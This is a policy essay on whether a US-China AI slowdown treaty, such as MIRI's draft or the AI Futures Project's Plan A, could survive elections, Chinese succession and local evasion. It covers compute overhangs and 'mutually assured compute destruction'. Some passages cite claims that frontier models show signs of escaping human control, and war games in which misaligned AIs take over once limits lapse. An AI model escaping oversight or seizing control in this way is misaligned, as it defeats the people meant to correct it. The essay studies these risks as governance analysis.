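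Supporters of a slowdown mostly talk about extinction, but that is not what worries people most. In an experiment with more than 10,000 participants, described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, reading about AI catastrophes raised people's concern about them, but participants remained more worried about present harms such as job losses, bias and disinformation. Campaigners for an agreement would therefore be tempted to talk about jobs and to promise protections that the agreement might not deliver.

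Warnings about future job losses do not seem to change what people want from government. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that AI would cause widespread job losses, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth was a control group. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their own jobs. They did not meaningfully change people's support for retraining or a universal basic income, or their view of when the losses would come. Zhang's earlier experiments on automation had similar results. If that holds outside surveys, most voters will demand action only after the losses arrive.

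### Campaigns with other aims

Opposition to data centers is the largest popular movement against AI in the United States. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it, found that local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects by March 2025 and another $98 billion in the next three months. Of the officials who had publicly opposed projects, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing populist, called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025. Voters rejected the industry's position on nearly every local ballot measure in 2026.

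The movement against data centers could slow AI development in the United States, since training requires them, but it does nothing to slow China. Its members want lower electricity bills, less noise and cleaner water, and a company can satisfy them by building somewhere else. An agreement might even provoke them, because both the MIRI draft and Plan A would put nearly all advanced chips in monitored sites, and new sites would still be built under Plan A. A county that has just defeated a data center may also oppose one with foreign auditors.

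Unions have concentrated on how employers use machines. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for higher pay and a ban on automation. The contract they later won restricts automated equipment at the ports. Film and television writers won limits on the use of AI in scripts in 2023. State governments have taken a similar approach. Brookings, an American think tank, lists a "right to retraining" and rules that require a human to stay involved in automated work among the emerging policies.

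None of these measures would limit which models laboratories may train, and a slowdown agreement would still let employers automate jobs. The MIRI draft explicitly allows people to keep using existing models. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if AI stayed at today's level, its spread through the economy over the next twenty years would change the world about as much as the internet did. Jobs would therefore keep disappearing after the agreement took effect.

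Plan A conflicts with the unions more directly. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own research first, and thinks the world would be much better off if they automated other people's jobs first and their own last. That order makes sense as a safety measure, because AI that does AI research could set off a sudden jump to superintelligence. But to a dockworker or an accountant, it would sound like a proposal to automate their job before an engineer's. The plan's principle of spreading AI widely, so that no company or country gets far ahead, would also spread the job losses.

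### Who would punish a president for leaving?

Parents' fear of fallout helped protect the Partial Test Ban from later presidents. Anger about jobs could do the same for an AI agreement if voters believed that leaving it would put them out of work.

Voters' anger over broken promises does little to restrain a successor who never promised to keep the agreement. But voters who fear for their jobs would punish any leader who lifted its limits on AI companies, no matter who signed it. The 2026 midterms gave politicians some reason to expect this, since all eleven candidates whom populist groups targeted over AI lost.

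Drafters could also link the agreement to jobs in its text. The MIRI draft would allow leaders to make a solution to unemployment one of the conditions for lifting the halt. Unions would then have a direct interest in keeping the halt, but it could last long after engineers had solved the safety problem.

A broad coalition has already endorsed limits on AI in writing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The first concern listed in its preamble was people becoming economically obsolete. Signatories included Susan Rice, a national security adviser under Obama, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement did not address how a ban would apply to China.

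### The same anger, aimed at China

Bannon has campaigned against the Chinese Communist Party for years, and his signature on that statement does not mean he would support Chinese inspections in Texas. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who wants mandatory testing of advanced models, is a clearer case. In November 2025 he and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed requiring large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. In January 2025 he had introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and stop American companies from doing AI research with Chinese partners. A president with Hawley's record could plausibly restrain American laboratories and refuse a joint agreement.

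The dockworkers' dispute shows how quickly an argument about automation can turn into one about foreigners. When Trump sided with the union in December 2024, he said the savings from automation were nowhere near worth the harm to American workers, and he criticized the foreign companies that profit from American ports. Foreign companies would be harder to blame for AI, because the best-known AI companies are American. But an agreement would create a foreign target. If it allowed Chinese companies to catch up while Americans were losing their jobs, an opponent could say that Washington had given away the country's lead and got nothing for its workers.

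Opponents could easily illustrate this by pointing to the inspectors. Plan A also includes a way to undo progress if the deal collapses, and one version would give each side kill switches for the other's new data centers. The argument for this is reasonable, since neither government could then gain much by breaking the deal and racing ahead with the chips built under it. But a thirty-second campaign advertisement could describe it as a Chinese off switch on American soil.

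Fear of losing a job does not always push people to the nationalist right, however. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed workers in Denmark, India, Britain and the United States. Among people who value work mainly for community or status, a stronger belief that AI would replace their job was associated with more support for redistribution. The association was small, about 0.12 of a standard deviation for the community-minded group, and the survey does not show which came first. Still, voters who want redistribution could accept an agreement, and Plan A would offer them a great deal of redistribution.

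Others may give up on politics. Researchers in Munich and Vienna analysed a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, according to a summary by LMU Munich. In most of these countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and people who thought so were less satisfied with democracy. The researchers also ran experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces workers trusted democracy less, and were less willing to take part in political debates about AI, than those who read that it creates work. Public anger may therefore do little to protect an agreement, because people who have stopped following the subject are unlikely to punish a president for quitting. Their withdrawal would also leave more influence to those with money at stake.

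### Voters and investors with something to lose

More people in Dixon's survey had gained from AI than had lost. About 9% reported a promotion they connected with AI, and 6% had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. If those proportions lasted, an agreement would have more opponents than supporters among workers whose careers AI had already changed. The workers who gained would also be easier to organise, because they know they have benefited.

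The potential gains for everyone else are large too. In the most extreme case in the AI company Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, economic output is 32% higher by 2030. The company has an interest in such forecasts, but if they are even partly right, a halt would deprive voters of future income and medical treatments. People rarely miss something they have never had, which would help the agreement at first. That would change if a country outside the agreement began to enjoy these gains.

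The industry also offers an alternative to limits. RAISE US, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, started with more than $500 million for training and new careers (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Gina Raimondo, its chief executive and Biden's former commerce secretary, warned of unemployment high enough to "destabilize our country and our democracy". She presents action on jobs as part of leading the world in AI, not as a reason to slow down. The money comes to about $330 for each of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, which is too little to retrain many workers, but it gives candidates something to offer worried workers without a treaty.

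A slowdown in AI would hurt people who never think about AI fastest through share prices. About three in five Americans own shares, directly or through retirement funds, and AI companies make up a large part of the market. On November 5, 2026, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction, and that they also had doubts about financing and returns. Nobody knows how much of the fall was due to the election result. But if the prospect of some local restrictions contributed to it, a binding cap on training could make share prices fall much further.

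The size of the loss would depend on the agreement. The MIRI draft would hurt chipmakers and AI developers, whose share prices reflect expectations of years of growth. Plan A would let the economy grow very fast but force the leading developers to publish the methods that set them apart, so their shareholders might lose money while the companies that use AI gained.

Investors would also have a continuing reason to want the agreement ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies make up 30% of a retirement fund and lose 40% of their value when the agreement is signed. The fund falls by 12%. A candidate who promises to leave the agreement is then offering the fund's members a gain of nearly 14%, if prices recover fully. That offer becomes less attractive as people retire, sell or get used to the lower price, so pressure from investors should be strongest in the first few years. An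 agreement signed in 2029 would face its first presidential election during that period, in 2032.

### Signing before the losses

The effect of public anger would depend on whether heavy job losses came before or after a government signed an agreement. Losses beforehand would make limits on AI popular and the negotiators' work at home easier, and angry voters would see the agreement as a response to their problem. If the losses came afterwards, voters would see the agreement as having failed to prevent them.

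The AI Futures Project's Plan A mostly follows the second order, with the signing in 2029 and most of the job losses after it. Employment would have to fall by about 18 million jobs a year after the signing to get from today's level to 27 million by 2036–37. In the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, the United States lost 8.7 million jobs in about two years. The 2032 and 2036 elections would both take place while these jobs were being lost.

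The plan relies on a citizens' dividend, which reaches $45,000 a year in 2032 in the scenario, and Kokotajlo expects people's material needs to be more than met. If he is right, earlier shocks are a less useful comparison, because laid-off steelworkers in Pennsylvania received far less. But voters also resented the decline of their region and their standing in it after those shocks, which a dividend may not repair. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that governments should use AI's gains to create jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. A challenger in 2036 could run on that argument and accuse the government of paying people to stay at home.

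Kokotajlo expects existing political factions to disappear and new ones to form around issues nobody argues about today. That forecast is awkward for a plan that needs each new government to keep approving higher ceilings. He also worries that governments will care less about citizens whose work they no longer need. Workers without jobs cannot strike, so they could defend or destroy an agreement only by voting and protesting.

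A halt like MIRI's would avoid most of this shock by stopping AI before it could do most jobs, but it would be hard for voters to appreciate this. They would see their retirement savings fall and more jobs lost to existing models, but not the hundred million jobs that more capable AI would have eliminated. Support would have to come from people who believed the halt had prevented those losses, and Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that forecasts of job losses persuade few people.

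Public anger therefore looks more likely to help a government sign an agreement than to help the next one keep it. The evidence about signing is better because it comes from polls and votes that have already taken place. The prediction about the next government depends on how people will react to job losses far larger than any researchers have studied, and it could be wrong if workers come to see the agreement as theirs, as parents did with the test ban.

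## Could a succession or unrest in China end an agreement?

Chinese citizens, unlike Americans, cannot vote out a leader who accepts limits on AI. But Xi Jinping will be 76 in 2029 and has no named successor, and in 2022 the Communist Party dropped zero-Covid, one of its most important policies, within two weeks of street protests. An agreement could also fail if provincial officials and companies ignored it, even without any decision in Beijing.

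### Who decides on a treaty

Under a 1990 law, Chinese ministries negotiate treaties, the State Council (China's cabinet) reviews them, and the legislature's Standing Committee votes on the important ones. Withdrawal follows the same steps. The Party leadership has already decided by the time of the vote, and Xi Jinping heads the Party commissions that control foreign policy and the armed forces. No minority in China can stop him from joining a treaty the way 34 senators can stop an American president.

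An agreement that Xi wanted would therefore meet little open resistance. The army, the ministries that promote industry and the provinces with data centers could all lose something from it, but they would argue in private, and foreign governments might not learn of the dispute until it was settled.

Little is publicly known about the November 2026 summit. Trump told reporters a day later that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said both wanted to keep people involved in military decisions. The official Chinese account is brief and adds little, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

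### A leader without an heir

The Party has begun choosing delegates for its 2027 congress. *"I Have No Successor"* (Lee, 2026) notes that a fourth term would take Xi to twenty years in power. The congress will probably change more below Xi than at the top. *With Harvard Diplomas but Loyal to the Party*, ZN.ua's summary of an Economist article, reports that "seventh generation" officials, mostly born in the 1970s, could hold more than 40% of the seats on the next Politburo, the body of about two dozen leaders that runs the Party. The summary adds that their different education and experience need not change policy. Some of them would be candidates to replace Xi while a slowdown agreement was in force.

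Xi would have to stay in power until he was 86 or 87 to avoid a succession before 2040. According to life tables for rich countries, roughly half of men aged 76 die before 87. Xi has better medical care than most men, but he could also retire, fall ill or lose power, so a handover during the agreement seems at least as likely as not.

Nobody outside the leadership knows how that handover would work. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, stepped down as Party leader in 2012 after ten years, but in 2018 the National People's Congress removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and the Party post never had a term limit. *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* (Yang, 2026) describes a dilemma common to dictators, for whom it is dangerous both to neglect the succession and to have an identifiable successor. Yang is a longtime critic of the Party, but recent events fit the argument. Some observers had regarded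 Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, as a possible successor. On November 24, 2026, the state news agency announced that he was under investigation for suspected severe violations of discipline and law (Xinhua, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026).

Chen's fall surprised even specialists. "We have no idea what got him in trouble," wrote Bishop (2026) in *Another Politburo member goes down*, a newsletter on Chinese politics. The rumours of the previous weeks had been about a different Politburo member. Chen had run the city where China had earlier that year set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, its main project in AI diplomacy.

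Chen was the fourth member of this Politburo to fall. Two of the others, He Weidong and Zhang Youxia, had been vice-chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces. The Politburo began with 24 members in October 2022, so one in six has fallen in about four years. If that rate continued, a Politburo member who sponsored an agreement in 2029 would have about a one-in-three chance of being purged within ten years. Four cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they show that an American negotiator could not count on any Chinese counterpart staying in place. In Japan, an agreement lost its defenders when one minister forced them into retirement. A successor to Xi could remove the officials who had arranged inspections as easily as Xi could remove generals who opposed them.

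The succession after Mao Zedong brought major changes at home but did not end the opening to the United States that he had begun. Mao died in September 1976, and within a month his successor had arrested Mao's widow and her closest allies. By the end of 1978, Deng Xiaoping was starting to dismantle Mao's economic system. Yet China and the United States established full diplomatic relations in January 1979. Deng shared Mao's fear of the Soviet Union and also wanted American technology, so he had his own reasons to continue the opening.

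Deng's promise on Hong Kong fared worse. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised to leave Hong Kong's way of life unchanged for fifty years after the 1997 handover. In 2017, under Xi, the Chinese foreign ministry called the treaty a historical document with no practical significance, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. Britain says China is breaking the treaty, and China denies it. The same party was in power throughout, and China never gave notice of withdrawal. A slowdown agreement could erode in the same way, with China defending each new restriction on inspectors as consistent with the text.

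### Would a successor share the fear?

A new leader would be more likely to keep an agreement if the Party had come to see losing control of AI as a danger to itself. There are signs that it has. On November 16, 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay titled *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the byline Qing Yuan. It said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the warning in a shorter article, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*

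According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the journal's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as something closer to a burst of progress.

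The essay's recommendations are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but does not call for slowing AI development. The essay suggests that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and build trust from there. It also opposes imposing a single model of regulation and defends each state's right to choose its own. A shared cap on training, checked by foreign inspectors, would be hard to reconcile with that position.

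MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements of this concern that Xi and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made before the essay. Ding told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. Chinese policymakers had also been preparing for some of the loss-of-control risks that Anthropic researchers warn about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

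The Chinese company Zhipu, however, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, these companies now seem to expect AI to match people but not to become superintelligent. If Chinese leaders think the same, they would have little reason to give up much to prevent superintelligence. Friedman criticises Plan A for assuming that the Party simply hasn't grasped the stakes and will change its mind once it does. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that at least some people in the Party have grasped them, and their proposals are very different from Plan A.

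### Jobs, growth and unrest

China's leaders have long treated unemployment as a political danger. The official jobless rate for urban people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then stopped publishing it. When publication resumed in January 2024, the rate excluded students. By that measure, it was 18.9% in August 2025, when a record 12.2 million graduates were entering the labour market. These figures do not measure AI's contribution, but with unemployment already this high, young Chinese have little protection if AI reduces hiring.

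China's government is already responding to AI's effect on work. Li Zhong, a vice minister of human resources, announced an employment initiative on October 10, 2026 (*China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances*, 2026). Two weeks later, the State Council's General Office issued guidelines with 18 tasks in six areas. The tasks include a system to assess the employment risks of adopting AI, early warnings of job losses and stronger social security for people in flexible work (Xinhua, *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances*, 2026). Under the guidelines, employers should use AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use in labour-intensive industries (Yicai Global, *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026).

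Courts have sided with some displaced workers. One in Hangzhou ruled that an employer broke the law by dismissing an employee after automating the job (iXBT's *Chinese Court Bars Firing an Employee Just Because AI Automated the Job* (2026)). In another report, a worker won double compensation after being laid off because AI had supposedly taken over the job (*Company Cites "AI Replacement" in Layoff, Worker Wins Double Compensation* (2026)). Under Chinese labour law, double compensation generally means two months' pay for each year of service. That may deter companies from dismissing long-serving staff, but it doesn't help graduates who can't find work. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) adds that workers remain vulnerable because top leaders are pushing AI adoption in a sluggish economy. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of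 more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

All this concerns how employers use AI, not how powerful it may become. The Party can therefore slow layoffs by decree without an international agreement, and it can keep an agreement while automation spreads. Job losses alone would give a Chinese leader little reason to break a cap on training, but slow growth would give a better one. If officials came to see more capable models as the best way to raise productivity while the workforce shrinks, they would see the cap as a limit on China's recovery.

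Past behaviour suggests that the Party can bear a great deal of economic pain when it wants to. State firms laid off more than 25 million workers around the turn of the century, and the government continued its reforms despite protests by some of them in the north-east. In January 2021, it banned commercial fishing in key waters of the Yangtze for ten years and moved about 230,000 fishers into other work or onto welfare. The ban is an example of the government accepting a decade of restraint and compensating those who lost out, although fishers have much less power than technology companies.

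The end of "zero-Covid" shows that the Party can quickly abandon a policy its leader has publicly backed. It had defended lockdowns and mass testing for almost three years, and Xi praised the policy at the October 2022 congress. Protests broke out in several large cities at the end of November, and on December 7 the government dropped most of the controls. The protests were not the only cause, since the Omicron variant was already outrunning the controls and the economy was suffering. A foreign government that had relied on Xi's speech to predict Chinese policy would have been wrong within two months.

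A Chinese leadership that wanted to leave an agreement might prefer appealing to nationalism over simply reversing its policy. Chinese schools teach the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers forced on the country in the nineteenth century, and inspections of Chinese data centers by American auditors would be easy to present as a new version of them. A leader who could no longer offer economic growth might expel the auditors to win support. The Party also controls the press, so it could keep the subject quiet for years if it valued the agreement. While the leadership supports an agreement, popular anger is therefore less likely to end it in China than in the United States, though a leadership that wanted to leave could make much more use of that anger.

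### When provinces and companies do not comply

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a twenty-year ban on building superintelligence. It relies on national regulators with enough independence from politicians to stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. China has no regulator of that kind. Its agencies enforce rules in campaigns when the leadership demands it and more loosely at other times. With the leadership's backing they can stop almost any company, as they did in November 2020 when they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. They cannot easily stop a company that the leadership wants to succeed.

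The careers of provincial and city officials have long depended partly on growth and investment, and a leading AI laboratory brings both. Several poorer provinces have built up national champions, such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui, or courted cloud computing centres, as Guizhou has. Officials there would have reason to delay an inspection or accept a doubtful report.

After Beijing launched a clean-air plan in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their factories. Compliance improved when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. The two provinces were also the main source of a breach of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012,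 and a year later researchers traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mostly Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply.

In that case, Beijing acted once outsiders had the evidence, which is encouraging. But the breach went on for about six years before anyone reported it, which would be more than half of an agreement that ran from 2029 to 2040.

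The thresholds in the MIRI draft leave room for this kind of evasion. A company could split a training run of 10²⁴ operations into a hundred pieces, each just under the 10²² limit that triggers approval, and run each on a separate cluster of 16 H100s. At a typical 40% of peak speed, each cluster would finish in about 18 days. The scheme would take 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million at 2025 prices. Merging separately trained pieces usually gives a weaker model than one continuous run. The chips would have to sit in many small sites, which only local officials are well placed to notice. The scheme could be tried in any country, but it would be harder to stop in China because a whistleblower there has no free press or independent court to turn to.

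Other arrangements could compensate for the lack of independent regulators. In China's civil nuclear industry, IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies that answer to the Party, and the system depends on technical competence and outside checks. A slowdown agreement could copy this by offering local officials equipment and training, which would also give inspectors a regular reason to visit. The Party also has committees inside research institutes and technology companies. If the leadership cared about the limits, it could use these committees to enforce them, a tool no American president has.

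### Which side is less reliable?

Dodge and Hochberg cite Beijing's past conduct to argue that it intends to cheat. They say it has taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations, much as Germany evaded the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union evaded nuclear limits. They also point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used an American AI model in 2025 to automate most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, a few months after China's premier had proposed a global AI organisation.

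China's record on bilateral deals is better evidence of how it might treat an AI agreement than the German and Soviet examples, which reveal little about China, or espionage, which breaks no AI agreement because none exists. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Reported intrusions from China fell for a time, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Under the trade deal of January 2020, China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years, but it bought less than 60% of the total it had promised. The pandemic explains some of that shortfall. These cases give reason to doubt that China would comply fully, but they do not show that Chinese leaders sign agreements planning to break them.

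Chinese analysts see the United States as the unreliable side. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for repeated one-sided export controls and exclusive clubs, and says the resulting loss of trust between major powers is blocking cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, sees a deep contradiction in Washington over who controls AI, noting that the American military reportedly used generative AI to select targets in Iran while the Pentagon was labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* records doubts that any current institution can turn good ideas into results. All three scholars still want a framework centred on the United Nations, whereas the MIRI draft proposes a council led by Washington and Beijing.

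China has a good argument that the United States is the less reliable partner. China helped negotiate the Iran nuclear deal, which Trump left while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, while China has stayed in. American rules on selling chips to China changed direction twice in nine months under one president.

In these examples the United States tends to leave openly, while China tends to stay and deliver less than it promised. Inspections are better suited to China's pattern because they are designed to find hidden shortfalls, but Friedman expects Beijing to resist them. He thinks a state can be good at some tasks and poor at others, and that China is good at directing firms and building infrastructure but much less suited to independent audits, truthful disclosure about military projects or limits on the Party's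 own discretion. So the one-party system's main advantage, its ability to order compliance and compensate those who lose out, would be strongest inside China, where foreigners would have the most trouble confirming compliance.

China's reasons to comply may also weaken with time. It still has difficulty making the most advanced chips in large numbers, so it would gain something from a deal that gave it access to foreign ones. According to Zhou, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 in one independent evaluation in July 2026, and the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. By the mid-2030s, China might make enough good chips to lose little by leaving the agreement. Xi would be in his eighties by then, so a leader who had no part in signing the agreement could be deciding whether it was still worthwhile.

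## What would happen if an agreement collapsed after several years?

If a new Chinese leader or American president abandoned Plan A in the 2030s, their country could advance AI much faster than it could in 2029, before the deal. Chip factories would have kept running while governments held back research on more capable AI, creating a compute overhang, a buildup of chips and methods that someone could use all at once. A later collapse would mean a larger overhang, but scientists would also have had longer to learn how to make AI safe. Whether a failed agreement would be worse than none depends on which effect is larger.

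### Dry tinder

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds the equipment for studying it out of dry wood. The fire represents an intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster.

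The AI Futures Project expects the world's compute to grow about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. It also estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Davidson combines these estimates to conclude that an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

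Unused methods would accumulate too. Governments under Plan A would decide which newly published algorithms are too dangerous to use, and a country that left could start using all the forbidden ones immediately. More companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and knowledge to start their own intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks a single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week, and a government that feared this would be tempted to go first. In the repeated game between countries A and B, the overhang increases the gain from cheating, so A would tolerate less risk of B leaving.

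Suppose an explosion would take 12 months with the chips that exist at the signing, compute then doubles every year, and methods don't improve. After five years there is 32 times as much compute. If ten times the compute gives five times the speed, 32 times the compute gives about 11 times the speed, and the explosion takes about a month. The last column of the table assumes that extra chips help much less.

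| Collapse after | Compute, relative to the signing | Length of explosion if 10× compute gives 5× speed | Length if 10× compute gives 2× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1× | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 2× | 7 months | 10 months |
| 3 years | 8× | 3 months | 6 months |
| 5 years | 32× | 1 month | 4 months |
| 10 years | 1,024× | 3 days | 6 weeks |

The shortest estimates are probably too low, because some research steps have to wait for the result of the step before, however many chips are available. If a tenth of the year's work had to be done in sequence, the explosion would take at least about five weeks. That is still less than the four months' notice that Finke suggests, and a country leaving Plan A would already have its data centers.

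Davidson doesn't think a failed deal would always be worse than none. If the race would almost certainly kill everyone, running it 100 times faster adds little danger. But if the risk of extinction was only 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion without a deal, the chips built during the deal could cause one. Governments would presumably sign only if they thought the race very dangerous, so by their own estimates they would have little to lose if the deal failed. The government that later broke the deal would probably be less worried, and so less careful with the chips it inherited.

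### Data centers as hostages

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem because Davidson had raised it in comments on a draft. It still wants compute to grow, partly because inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas, which leak to secret projects. Extra chips would also let companies choose safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could keep using models that reason in readable text, even though models that reason in a form nobody can read are more efficient.

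The project's answer to the overhang is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would make the growth in compute reversible. It would work as follows:

1. Each country puts an agreed stock of chips into "cold storage", out of its rival's reach. The stocks match the balance of compute before the deal.
2. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its new ones in Canada, next to the United States.
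3. The new chips work only while they keep receiving coded messages from the rival country.
4. Chip factories and robots go into special zones that the rival could also easily destroy.
5. If the deal breaks down, the rival stops sending the messages and moves to seize the data centers. The staff destroy the chips before they leave, so nobody captures them.
6. The other side does the same, and both countries fall back on their cold storage.

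Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that either the coded messages or the foreign sites might be enough, but that he would use both. The sites are abroad because a Chinese missile attack on data centers in Northern Virginia could start a world war. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, they are close to the rival because distant sites would make it more likely that the two countries fought over them, that one side kept its chips, or that neither bothered to destroy the other's.

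Kokotajlo wants destroying data centers to be so expensive that no government would do it over a tariff. Governments would settle smaller disputes through ordinary diplomatic pressure and destroy data centers only to stop something they feared more, such as a rival's attempt to reach superintelligence alone.

### Would a government go through with it?

Davidson's main worry is that no government would punish a cheater by destroying its data centers. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects a strike to bring one in return, but here the same expectation would discourage punishment. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. By then the Americans might have copied their best models to a safe place. Destruction would also worsen China's position in the race that followed, because in the scenario's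 2040 China has more than half as much compute as the United States but would have only a tenth as much in cold storage.

Carrying out the threat would mean destroying the cheater's data centers, the factories that could quickly rebuild them, and the robots that could rebuild the factories. Together these make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to relax export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against destruction to be far greater.

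If detecting a breach took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. A cheater could also disable the shutdown codes and fly in troops to defend its data centers. To speed up detection, Kokotajlo proposes publishing research logs as the work happens, so that rival companies and governments could spot a breach at once. That would probably work better than monthly audits, but it would not help against a government that had found a way to falsify the logs.

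A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the AI Futures Project's plan explains how the United States and China could cripple each other's economies but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to learn on the job, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees. The critic doubts that either government would sign without a fixed procedure for settling disputes, or that any procedure acceptable to Washington would suit Beijing. One of the scenario's authors replied that the project would welcome a better structure, but that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still improve on no deal.

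A country could also have reasons to strike without any breach. The critic suggests that China might do so if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than the American one did, because it would then lose less from mutual destruction. Missile warning systems can show whether an attack is under way, but experts, who often disagree, would have to judge whether an AI project is dangerous. Friedman expects "use-it-or-lose-it pressures", under which a government that fears an attack on its data centers acts first. False alarms would therefore be especially dangerous. Unlike nuclear submarines, which a country can hide and use to retaliate after an attack, the Mongolian data centers are meant to be easy to destroy.

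A newly elected American government would inherit this arrangement and depend more on Chinese codes every year as more of the economy came to run on the new chips. The critic adds that Beijing would likewise fear that an unstable American president might set off the destruction on a whim. A new president who disliked the arrangement could approve a large data center in Texas without Chinese codes instead of withdrawing from the agreement. This would be popular with many voters, and China would have to decide whether to treat it as the beginning of an exit.

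Politics in the host countries could also change. Kokotajlo thinks that several countries would welcome the money and influence, and that negotiators could pick another country if Canada refused. That may be true when the agreement is signed. But Canada holds a federal election at least every five years, and a new government there might not want Chinese data centers that the American army could seize at any moment.

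Davidson suggests taking the decision away from politicians as the overhang grows, by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centers if they detect a violation. This would remove the risk that leaders hesitate and make the threat more believable. But any candidate could campaign on switching the system off, and a country that switched it off would alarm its rival at least as much as one that left the agreement.

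### What the years of delay would buy

Kokotajlo accepts that the threat might fail. In his example, a new president who is very enthusiastic about AI takes office after several years of progress on alignment. American companies say they can now reach superintelligence safely, other governments are doubtful but not frightened enough to destroy their own economies, and the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo still thinks this would be much better than racing today, because people would have had years to develop and criticise safety arguments. If the deal broke down and the race resumed, he expects the outcome to be at least as good as if there had been no deal.

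This reply is strongest if safety depends more on what people know when an explosion starts than on how fast it then runs, but it assumes that researchers use the delay well. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives its author's guesses at the chance of a great future as 95% for a well-run ten-year Plan A, 50% for a crude ten-year cap on compute with no exemption for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. The first two figures are for slowdowns that last the full ten years, so they are weak evidence about a collapse in the third year. The author also warns that a badly run slowdown could do net harm by using up political support and a lead over rivals while compute accumulates.

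The AI Futures Project has run about ten war games that began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. On average, these games went much better than the ones without such an agreement. But Kokotajlo recalls roughly two in which governments restricted compute without monitoring its use and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. About ten games played by invited participants cannot show how likely this is, but a change of government was a natural way for the players to end a deal.

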